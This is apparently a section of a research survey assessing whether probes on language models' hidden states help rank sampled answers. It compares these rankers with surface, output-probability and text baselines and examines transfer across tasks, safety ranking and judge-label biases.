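*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) contains the clearest test of surface cues. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. In the synthetic logic task, the model was given facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

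The model wrote four answers to each question, and a linear probe on the hidden states of the complete answers picked one. A second selector used only an answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer contained a final-answer line and whether it hit the token limit. Kirin compared the two on questions that had both right and wrong candidates.

| Candidates | Questions | Correct by random choice (expected) | Correct by surface features | Correct by probe |
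|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled answers | 39 | 23.0 | 35 | 34 |
| Only answers with a readable result | 32 | 20.7 | 24 | 27 |

In the first test, the probe beat random choice by a wide margin but did no better than the surface features. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer had no result that a program could extract. In 26 of those groups, avoiding such answers guaranteed a correct choice.

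For the second test, Kirin resampled until every question had four readable answers. The probe then led by three questions, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 25. The result is compatible with a useful signal beyond the surface features and also with none.

Length limits can also distort the labels. In an earlier test on GSM8K, Kirin stopped each answer after 224 tokens, and 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. Many of the answers originally labeled wrong had therefore been cut off before they finished, and a probe could predict those labels by detecting slow or wordy solutions. The same risk applies to Language Ranker, which treats unreadable answers as wrong, and to TrajSelector, which was trained on responses with a length limit.

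Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with simple scores that need no training, including the answer's total or average log-probability, its length, its number of steps, and the entropy of the next-token predictions, which measures how spread out those predictions are. They picked the best simple score for each pair of generator and dataset after seeing the results, which favors the simple scores.

| Dataset | HSRM's average lead over the best simple score (points) | Range across four generators |
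|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| AIME | 0.0 | −1.6 to 1.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.6 |

HSRM beat the best simple score in 12 of the 16 combinations, tied in two and lost in two. Its average lead was 0.6 points. With Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, choosing the shortest answer gave 87.6% accuracy and HSRM gave 87.8%. Different simple scores were best in different combinations, so a user who had to choose one in advance would usually get lower accuracy than the best one gave here. HSRM's practical advantage may be that it works fairly consistently without this choice.

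### Clues in the visible text

Surface features are a weak test of how much information the text contains, because a capable model can extract much more from it. Kirin therefore compared the probe with text classifiers given the same tokens. Both used only the first 48 tokens of an answer, which come before the model states a conclusion.

Much of the apparent benefit of using hidden states came from detecting hard questions. On 1,164 logic questions, adding hidden states to the model's token probabilities raised pooled AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included features of the question, such as the length of the proof it required, the gain fell to 0.053, and its 95% interval included zero.

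Comparing answers to the same question removed question difficulty as an explanation. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did so in 75%, and DeBERTa, a pretrained language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, did so in 72%. The hidden states contained a real signal about the particular answer, but the first 48 tokens of text contained about as much.

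Part of that signal was how early an answer reached its conclusion. In most pairs, the wrong answer did so sooner than the right one. Across all 237 pairs in the second set of questions, the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those where the wrong answer concluded first and in 52% of the others. On GSM8K, where the timing hardly differed between right and wrong answers, the probe scored the right one higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

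For HSRM's text comparison, Li and Zhu trained a text-only scorer from random weights, and it had a within-question AUROC of 0.519. The results above suggest that a pretrained classifier might have done much better, but Kirin's test used a different model and task, so we can't tell from it how much better.

### What hidden states add to the output

A stricter test first combines everything available from the output and then measures how much the hidden states improve the prediction. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this test on two cybersecurity tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. In the recall task, a model had to name the catalog identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer was wrong if it included an identifier that did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

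Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. A separate classifier scored each kind, and a final classifier combined the scores. The version with hidden states added one more score, so both versions had the same output information.

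| Generator | Task | AUROC, output only | AUROC, hidden states only | AUROC, both | Gain over output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The hidden states performed better on their own in the recall task but added more to the baseline in the multiple-choice task. The recall baseline left almost no room for improvement. With Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test answers, so a classifier could partly succeed by remembering which ones were invented.

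The multiple-choice gain also depended on how complete the baseline was. Llama often explained its choice, but the original baseline included only the text of the selected option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The remaining gain was clearly above zero, so the hidden states contained predictive information that the fuller baseline did not capture.

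All these figures are pooled AUROC. In the multiple-choice task, each question contributed only one response, so the experiment couldn't measure ranking within a question. Some of the gain may reflect question difficulty that the word-based prompt classifier missed.

Other studies also find that probe signals overlap heavily with simpler information. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Measures based on the output could not recover the rest, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with baselines that use only the prompt. In predicting correctness, the probe's accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the baseline's over all questions, 3.0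 points higher within one category and 2.5 points lower within another. These differences are within the variation between test folds.

The same paper gives a reason to expect a weak signal of correctness. Whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and the model can write the answer without representing that relation. Refusal differs because the model computes the choice to refuse, so its hidden states must contain something that produces that choice.

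The output baseline also has to use the model's probabilities, because comparing a probe with the printed answer alone can exaggerate the probe's advantage. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question in one test, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe scored 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" scored 0.887, so most of the probe's apparent advantage came from comparing it with the printed answer. The model's low accuracy was mainly due to a badly placed threshold between the two answers, and was therefore weak evidence that the probe had found information missing from its output. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.989 and the difference between the output scores 0.979.

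### Testing with another model's hidden states

If a generator's hidden states contain private information about what it knows, they should predict its mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave all three models the same questions and trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict whether a given one of the three would answer correctly.

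On the full test sets, a model's own states generally predicted its success no better than another model's states did. This was true for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. One reason is that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. A probe can therefore predict one model's success by detecting whether the question is easy for another.

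Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, they still had none. This fits the idea that recalling a fact depends on what the particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is similar for models of the same size.

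These probes used only the question, before the model had written an answer, so the result concerns question difficulty and isn't direct evidence about ranking candidates. It does show how a probe can reach a high pooled AUROC without private information. Piotrowski and colleagues found something similar for finished answers. LiLaVe did almost as well with Llama's hidden states as with those of the model that had written the answers.

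Work by Cheang and colleagues, as summarized by Ashuach and colleagues, suggests a limit even for factual recall. When a model answers wrongly because it has retrieved incorrect knowledge, its hidden states look the same as those behind a correct answer. A probe that detects whether the model recalled something could reject a guess, but if the model has firmly associated a song with the wrong singer, the probe would give that answer a high score.

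### The case for hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest opposing evidence. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers to one question. The measure, K, is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states has a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. K avoids the main problem with pooled AUROC because it only compares answers to the same question.

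One table gives scores for answers to a real question, which asks what company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. For each answer, the table shows Gemma-2-9B's probability of writing it, the model's probability of calling it true when asked, and the score from a linear probe.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe score |
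|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks three of them correctly, so K is 0.375. Asking the model whether the answer is true ranks five correctly, so K is 0.625; the tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group does not count as correct. The probe ranks all eight correctly, even though its highest score, 0.465, would be a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

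The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. They added the reference answer whenever the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. The probe had a higher average K than every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

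On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, though the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The model's probability of writing the reference answer was close to zero, so it can't explain the ranking. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information about correctness that sampling does not reveal.

The gains from selection were much smaller. The table shows accuracy when each method chose from the 1,000 sampled answers. For comparison, it also includes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

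| Method | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority voting | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 points (a relative 12%), majority voting by 1.7 points and the highest-probability answer by 1.4. The model's own judgment of whether an answer is true was the best output-based score in every ranking test, but it is missing from this comparison. Choosing answers by that score might have narrowed the probe's lead further, although it requires the model to process every candidate again.

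Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by this measure, yet the probe beat the highest-probability answer by only 0.5 points when choosing among Gemma's answers. The added reference answers help explain the mismatch, because they count toward K but a ranker can't return an answer that the model never wrote. When Gekhman and colleagues added them to the candidates, the probe's average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%.

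The results on factual questions therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. In both studies, a probe chose answers about as well as majority voting or slightly better, and fell far short of the oracle. Gekhman and colleagues focus on what the hidden states contain, while Xi and colleagues stress how little they help with selection. The probe's small advantage in *Inside-Out* may come from its training pairs, which contrast a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and from using hidden states that include the answer itself.

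### Large gains over a weak baseline

Armstrong and colleagues report that choosing multiple-choice answers with a direction in the hidden states worked far better than choosing them with the model's own probabilities. The size of that gain depends on how they used the probabilities.

Each prompt contained a question and one option, and the baseline scored the option by the average log-probability of its words. That score depends on how common the wording is, and the model cannot compare the options. A fairer baseline would list all the options with letters in the prompt and score each option by the probability of its letter.

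The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the baseline was right on only 29% to 40%. The wording of the answers could also have raised the direction's accuracy there. For instance, if true answers tend to be more cautious in tone than false ones, a probe can choose correctly from tone alone.

These gains therefore don't show that hidden states contain more information than the output. This limitation doesn't affect the comparison of layers, because a better baseline would not change which layer scored highest.

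The direction did poorly on sampled answers, which a ranker has to choose among. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to pick one of five answers to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for the oracle. They attributed the poor result to the difference in format between short multiple-choice options and freely written answers.

### Baselines for a convincing test

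Each of these studies rules out some simple explanations and leaves others open. A convincing test of a ranker would include most of the following comparisons on the same candidates:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Majority voting, or the number of matching answers | The ranker detects which answer the generator favors |
| Length, format and whether the answer hit the token limit | The ranker avoids unfinished or badly formatted answers |
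| Log-probability, entropy and the model's own true-or-false judgment | The ranker detects confidence already present in the output |
| A pretrained text model fine-tuned on the same labels | The text reveals as much as the hidden states |
| Another model's hidden states for the same text | The signal is not specific to the generator |
| The answer without the question | The ranker detects the typical wording of correct answers |
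| Training on shuffled labels | An error in the evaluation inflates the scores |

Shuffled labels can expose problems that the other baselines miss. In one of Kirin's experiments, which ranked answers from public datasets, probes trained on shuffled labels chose the best candidate 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% for random choice. Kirin could not explain the excess and compared each real probe with its own shuffled version instead of with chance. Earlier versions of the work also had inflated results because related examples appeared in both training and test data, and because a scorer had learned to give higher scores to whichever answer came first.

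Researchers should also train one selector on all the output-based and surface signals together, as Li and colleagues did for error detection, then add the hidden states and measure the change. They should measure it in within-question AUROC and selection accuracy, since a gain in pooled AUROC may come entirely from recognizing hard questions. None of these studies has run this test on finished candidates with the full set of baselines.

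Accuracy on all questions hides most of the difference between selectors, because the choice of selector doesn't matter when the candidates are all right or all wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for mixed questions, which have both right and wrong candidates, solves this but requires many more questions. Suppose a ranker is 9 points more accurate on mixed questions than a selector that uses surface features, and exactly one of the two is right on 30% of them. A paired test would need about 290 mixed questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, while Kirin's second test had 32.

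## Results on new tasks and on open-ended answers

Training a ranker requires labelled answers to questions like the ones it will be used on, and collecting them for every task is expensive. Transfer tests check whether the labels can be reused by training a ranker on one kind of question and testing it on another. They also hint at what the ranker has learned, because an unfinished answer looks much the same in any task, while the signs of a bad algebraic step may be no use for judging answers to trivia questions.

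### Transfer within mathematics and between mathematics and code

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of Language Ranker on each of the seven problem types in MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator. They tested every version on all seven types.

| Problem type tested | Trained on the same type (%) | Trained on another type, average (%) | Trained on another type, lowest (%) |
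|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 67.5 | 65.1 | 63.0 |
| Algebra | 61.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Number theory | 38.7 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| Counting and probability | 43.9 | 41.4 | 38.6 |
| Geometry | 37.4 | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| Intermediate algebra | 22.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Precalculus | 33.9 | 31.6 | 31.0 |

Training on a different type lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average over the 42 combinations, with losses from 0.2 to 5.3 points. (The paper reports a loss of 0.0 for training on prealgebra and testing on geometry, but its accuracy scores give 4.0.) The ranker trained on intermediate algebra lost the most, 3.7 points on average. Accuracy was lowest on that type, so its training answers probably included fewer correct ones.

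A two-point loss on a single problem type means little. If the 1,000 test problems were spread evenly, each type would have about 143, and two points would be about three problems. But on all seven types, the ranker trained on that type did best. If all the rankers were equally good, this would happen by chance only about once in 820,000 tries. Matching the problem type seems to help a little, although tuning each ranker on its own type may explain some of the advantage.

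The same group also tested transfer between mathematics and code. The table adds the methods that need no labels at all.

| Method | MATH (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First sampled answer | 25.1 | 41.9 |
| Beam search | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Majority voting | 44.9 | 41.9 |
| Listwise ranker trained on the other task | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| Listwise ranker trained on the same task | 46.3 | 54.5 |

Both transferred rankers beat the GPT-2 reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the target task. On MBPP, the ranker trained on mathematics gained 9.3 points over the first answer, compared with 12.6 for the in-domain ranker. On MATH, however, the ranker trained on code did worse than majority voting. The rankers may transfer partly because they learn to avoid answers garbled by the high sampling temperature, which are easy to recognize in any task.

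Li and Zhu trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and tested it on 523 harder questions from OlympiadBench without further training. With either training set, it beat the 55-million-parameter text verifier EORM at all four generator sizes and came close to the 7-billion-parameter process reward model. All three scorers remained far below the oracle.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show how much HSRM's training contributed. Even when trained on OlympiadBench, HSRM beat the best of the untrained scores, such as log-probability, by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. A transferred ranker could lose that lead and still look competitive with the other verifiers. Li and Zhu do not compare the transferred rankers with the untrained scores.

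### Transfer across different skills

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran the widest transfer test, reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They generated answers to ten datasets with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The datasets covered factual questions, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, logical inference between sentences, and judging whether a film review is positive.

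Their linear probes read the hidden state at the exact answer, the words that decide whether a response is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, pooled AUROC rose from 0.71 at the last token of the response to 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. On arithmetic problems, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92.

These gains may be somewhat inflated. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues located correct answers by searching the response for the reference answer, and used a language model to locate incorrect ones. The chosen position could therefore differ slightly between right and wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the generator's knowledge. A deployed ranker would have to locate every answer without the reference.

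For the transfer test, they trained a probe on each dataset and applied it to the other nine. They reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no score could fall below 0.5. Most scores were above 0.5, but that doesn't by itself show broad transfer. This scoring makes sense for testing whether two datasets share a signal, even a reversed one, but it is too generous for a ranker. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 would score 0.7, although it would tend to prefer wrong answers.

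Orgad and colleagues also compared the probes with a score that comes from the generator's output and needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens. When they subtracted this score's AUROC from the probes' AUROC, little of the transfer remained. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Probes also transferred better from TriviaQA to arithmetic than from arithmetic to TriviaQA, and the researchers could not explain why.

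### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues also used their probes to select answers, this time training and testing on the same task. They sampled 30 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and chose the one with the highest probe score. The three tasks were TriviaQA, arithmetic word problems and WinoBias. In WinoBias, the model has to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to in a sentence that may contradict gender stereotypes about jobs.

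| Generator | TriviaQA, voting (%) | TriviaQA, probe (%) | Arithmetic, voting (%) | Arithmetic, probe (%) | WinoBias, voting (%) | WinoBias, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65 | 62 | 49 | 60 | 62 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67 | 71 | 57 | 70 | 77 | 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68 | 68 | 62 | 70 | 66 | 84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71 | 73 | 91 | 91 | 76 | 83 |

The probe beat majority voting in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost in one. Its average lead was less than one point on TriviaQA, 8 points on arithmetic and 12 points on WinoBias. The TriviaQA result is consistent with the small gains that Gekhman et al. and Xi et al. found on factual questions.

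The WinoBias result is hard to interpret. Each question has only two possible answers and the sentences follow a narrow pattern, so a probe trained on about 1,500 labelled examples might learn to solve the task itself and correct the generator's stereotypes, instead of detecting which answer the generator already represents as right.

The probe helped most when the generator usually gave the same wrong answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon. On TriviaQA questions where one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples but the right one also appeared, the probe was correct 53% of the time. Voting necessarily scored 0% on these questions because it picks the most common answer. The probe did worse than voting on questions that the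 generator mostly answered correctly, scoring 89% compared with 99%.

### Why rankers transfer in some tests and fail in others

A ranker can combine signals that many tasks share with signals specific to one task. Suppose it scores each answer by adding two numbers, one reflecting the generator's confidence and the other reflecting errors specific to algebra. Suppose also that, on algebra, each number averages 1 higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one, and that the two differences are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The right answer then gets the higher total in 92% of pairs.

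On a task where the second number is unrelated to correctness, it only adds noise. The ranker then places the right answer higher in 76% of pairs, whereas confidence alone would do so in 84%. The ranker still appears to transfer if it is compared only with chance, since 76% is well above that. Orgad and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they compared transferred probes with the generator's logits.

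Different types of mathematics problem probably share much of the second signal too, so little is lost in transfer between them. The experiments also set different standards for success. Zhang and colleagues compared final accuracy with that of noisy single samples, so much of the improvement required only avoiding badly damaged answers. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer on each generator's most probable response, which left less damaged text to detect, and checked whether the probe added anything to the logits. Making the same comparison with logits on Language Ranker's candidates would show how much of its transfer from mathematics to code depends on more than the generator's confidence.

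Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models represent truthfulness through several skill-specific mechanisms. This could explain why a probe fails to transfer between tasks, but the failure doesn't establish it, because a probe trained on one dataset can rely on cues specific to that dataset even if a more general signal is also present. Orgad and colleagues suggest improving transfer by training on several kinds of task at once, which would penalize such cues. For now, a ranker needs a new test, and probably some new labels, whenever the questions call for a different skill.

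### What to redo after a generator update

All of these transfer tests use the same generator. A different generator needs its own ranker. If the same generator is trained further, the old ranker usually still produces scores, but nothing warns the user if those scores have become unreliable.

The developer can reuse the questions, reference answers and labelling programs, but has to sample new answers, label them and measure the old ranker's within-question AUROC on them. If the AUROC has fallen, the developer then repeats the layer sweep, retrains the ranker and tests it on separate questions.

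Another option is to run the old labelled answers through the new generator and collect its hidden states. This takes one pass per answer and no new labels, but the ranker then learns from the old generator's mistakes, which may differ from the new one's. This is most useful when people wrote the labels, because a program can't easily produce replacements.

### General instructions and labels from a judge model

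Many requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining an idea, have no reference answer. Zhang and colleagues tested Language Ranker on such requests using Llama-3.1-8B-Base, a version without instruction tuning. The training labels were DeepSeek-V3's grades for answers to 1,000 requests from Dolly, a public collection.

The test used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with an automatic judge. The judge compares each chosen answer with one from a reference model, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a win rate of 50% would mean parity with the instruction-tuned version. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning they are statistically adjusted to reduce the effect of the judge's preference for longer answers.

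| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| First sampled answer | 19.0 |
| Beam search | 20.4 |
| Reward model from GPT-2 | 27.1 |
| Pointwise ranker | 27.1 |
| Listwise ranker | 30.7 |
| Reward model from the generator | 31.6 |

The listwise ranker's win rate came within 0.9 points of the large reward model's. With 805 instructions, the standard error of one win rate is about 1.6 points, so the two are indistinguishable here. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because all the trained scorers learned from the same judge's grades.

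The pointwise ranker did no better than the GPT-2 model. One reason may be that, unlike the listwise ranker, it doesn't use the instruction's vector to rank answers when trained on grades.

These results cover only one generator and one benchmark. The paper also lists results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but five of the six values are identical to the MATH accuracies it reports for Llama-3.1-8B. This is very likely a copying error, so the Qwen results can't be used as evidence.

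### Ranking answers by safety

*Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by several members of the same group, applies nearly the same design to safety. Its method, Safety Representation Ranking (SRR), is a listwise ranker with fewer than 5 million parameters. SRR takes its vectors from about 25% depth rather than 60%, and the paper does not compare the two depths.

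Du and colleagues sampled answers to harmful requests from three 7-billion-parameter models. One prompt included examples that encouraged the model to comply, and another included examples of refusal. They labelled answers as safe if they contained words such as "Sorry" and "unable", and as harmful if they contained words such as "sure" and "certainly". They trained on 50 requests from each of three datasets.

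In the main test, SRR had to pick the safe answer from a prepared pair, so guessing would score 50%. In a separate test, it chose among answers the model generated during the test, and the baseline was the model's most probable answer.

| Dataset | GPT-2 baseline, pairs (%) | SRR, pairs (%) | SRR trained on another dataset, pairs (%) | Most probable answer, live (%) | SRR, live (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
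| HarmBench | 44.7 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| SorryBench | 54.9 | 87.9 | 78.2 | 65.3 | 76.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 62.5 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 24.6 | 39.0 |

A program that searched for the same keywords would get nearly every pair right, so despite its high scores on pairs, SRR may have learned little more than how refusals are worded. The results on transfer between datasets have the same problem, since all three datasets contain similar requests and were labelled by the same rule.

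The live results are more relevant to actual use, but they show smaller gains. With Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, SRR improved the score by 0.7 points, or about one request. On JailbreakBench, it improved the score by an average of 14 points across two models, but 61% of the chosen answers were still unsafe. Du and colleagues do not report how often at least one candidate was safe, so these failures could come from the ranker or from a lack of safe candidates.

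SRR picked the better answer only 52.5% of the time on BBQ, which tests for stereotyped answers. This supports the suspicion that SRR depends on refusal cues, because a biased answer and an unbiased one can both be short and polite, with no apology to tell them apart.

Du and colleagues also tested whether a safety ranker makes answers to ordinary questions worse. With ten candidates per MATH problem from Qwen2.5-7B, versions of SRR trained on the three safety datasets scored 68.5% to 69.1%, compared with 68.7% without ranking. Language Ranker, trained on correctness, reached 74.8% with the same model. The safety rankers made almost no difference, so hidden-state rankers do not learn to recognize good answers in general from just any labels. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a harder and better test of excessive caution than mathematics.

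### Reward models on stored embeddings

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, train small scorers on hidden states mainly to make reward-model research cheaper. They used the Helpful and Harmless parts of an Anthropic dataset, with 40,000 prompts each, and generated answers with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then ran each answer through Gemma-2B and stored one vector of 2,048 numbers. The scorer is either a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters or a set of decision trees, which trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

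To control the quality of the labels, Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model as the annotator and added errors to its preferences. They varied the error rate from 5% to about 45% and the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000. The scorers consistently beat a GPT-2 reward model. Against a reward model fine-tuned from Gemma-2B, they did as well or better when labels were few or very noisy. As the labels became more numerous and accurate, the scorers still did about as well as the Gemma-2B model on the Harmless data but did worse on the Helpful data.

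The difference between the two datasets fits the results for SRR. Whether an answer refuses a harmful request is probably easy to read from one vector, whereas helpfulness depends on many details. The results also suggest that, with more or better grades, the large reward model might have scored higher than Language Ranker on AlpacaEval instead of nearly tying with it.

Sun and colleagues describe the vectors as a by-product of generation that needs no extra computation. This is true when the model that generates the answer also supplies the vectors. But their setup needs an extra forward pass through Gemma-2B for answers from Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Zhang and colleagues name this extra pass as the main difference from their own method. A 2-billion-parameter model needs about a quarter as much arithmetic to process an answer as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write it.

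In return for the extra pass, the scorer can still run after a generator update, although its accuracy on the new answers needs checking.

### What a ranker learns from its labels

A ranker trained on a judge's grades learns to predict those grades, including the judge's mistakes. One well-known mistake is favoring longer answers. AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length, but warns that they may still favor models trained on the outputs of its GPT-4 judge. Correcting the final evaluation also doesn't correct the grades used to train the ranker.

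Choosing the best of many answers makes such a bias worse. Suppose the quality and length of answers vary independently, and a judge's grade is quality plus half of length, both measured in standard deviations. If a ranker predicts this grade perfectly and chooses from ten answers, its choice will be 0.69 standard deviations longer than usual on average. With 100 answers, the excess rises to 1.12. The chosen answers also get better, but by about 11% less than if the judge had ignored length.

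The grading instructions can introduce other preferences. Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a point for answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and to give zero for answers that were repetitive or not concise. The first rule rewards a style that a ranker can learn to favor whether or not users like it. The second may counteract a preference for long answers.

More labels or more scorers will not remove a bias that every label shares. Sun and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten small scorers and found that this helped most when the labels were noisy. Averaging cancels errors that differ between scorers, but if the judge always favors long answers, all ten scorers will learn to favor them too.

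A developer can check for this problem by measuring the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question, and by comparing answers of similar length. Grades from a second judge would reveal biases specific to the first, but two language models may have the same biases. Ratings from people who did not supply the training labels would be the best check.

### Personal rankers

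If a ranker reproduces the taste of whoever labelled its data, one could train it on a single user's taste. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose running rankers on users' own devices, where each would learn continually from its user's behavior. They did not test this with individual users, but it is feasible because rankers need little compute.

The harder problem is getting enough labels. For general instructions, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests and had a model grade all 100,000. A person grading ten answers a day would need 27 years to do the same. Far fewer labels might be enough. The smallest training set Sun and colleagues tried had 500 comparisons, which would take 50 days at ten a day, but those labels came from a single consistent annotator and covered one type of preference.

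Clicks and follow-up questions are also a poor substitute for ratings. A user normally sees only the answer the ranker chose, so these actions give no direct evidence about the other nine. The ranker could therefore keep choosing one style even if the user would have preferred another. Occasionally showing two answers would help, but the user would have to do more.

A convincing test of personal rankers would have many people rate the same sets of answers. Researchers would train one ranker on each person's ratings and another on everyone's ratings combined, then compare them on new questions. Each personal ranker would have to predict that person's choices better than the shared ranker and other people's rankers do. If the shared ranker predicts them better, the person has supplied too few ratings or has fairly typical tastes, and a separate ranker brings no benefit.

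Each generator update could make every user's ranker unreliable at the same time, and the provider can't ask everyone to start rating again. To retrain the rankers, the system would have to keep the text of each rated answer and run it through the new generator. This requires central computing, and it is unclear who would store the record of each person's preferences.
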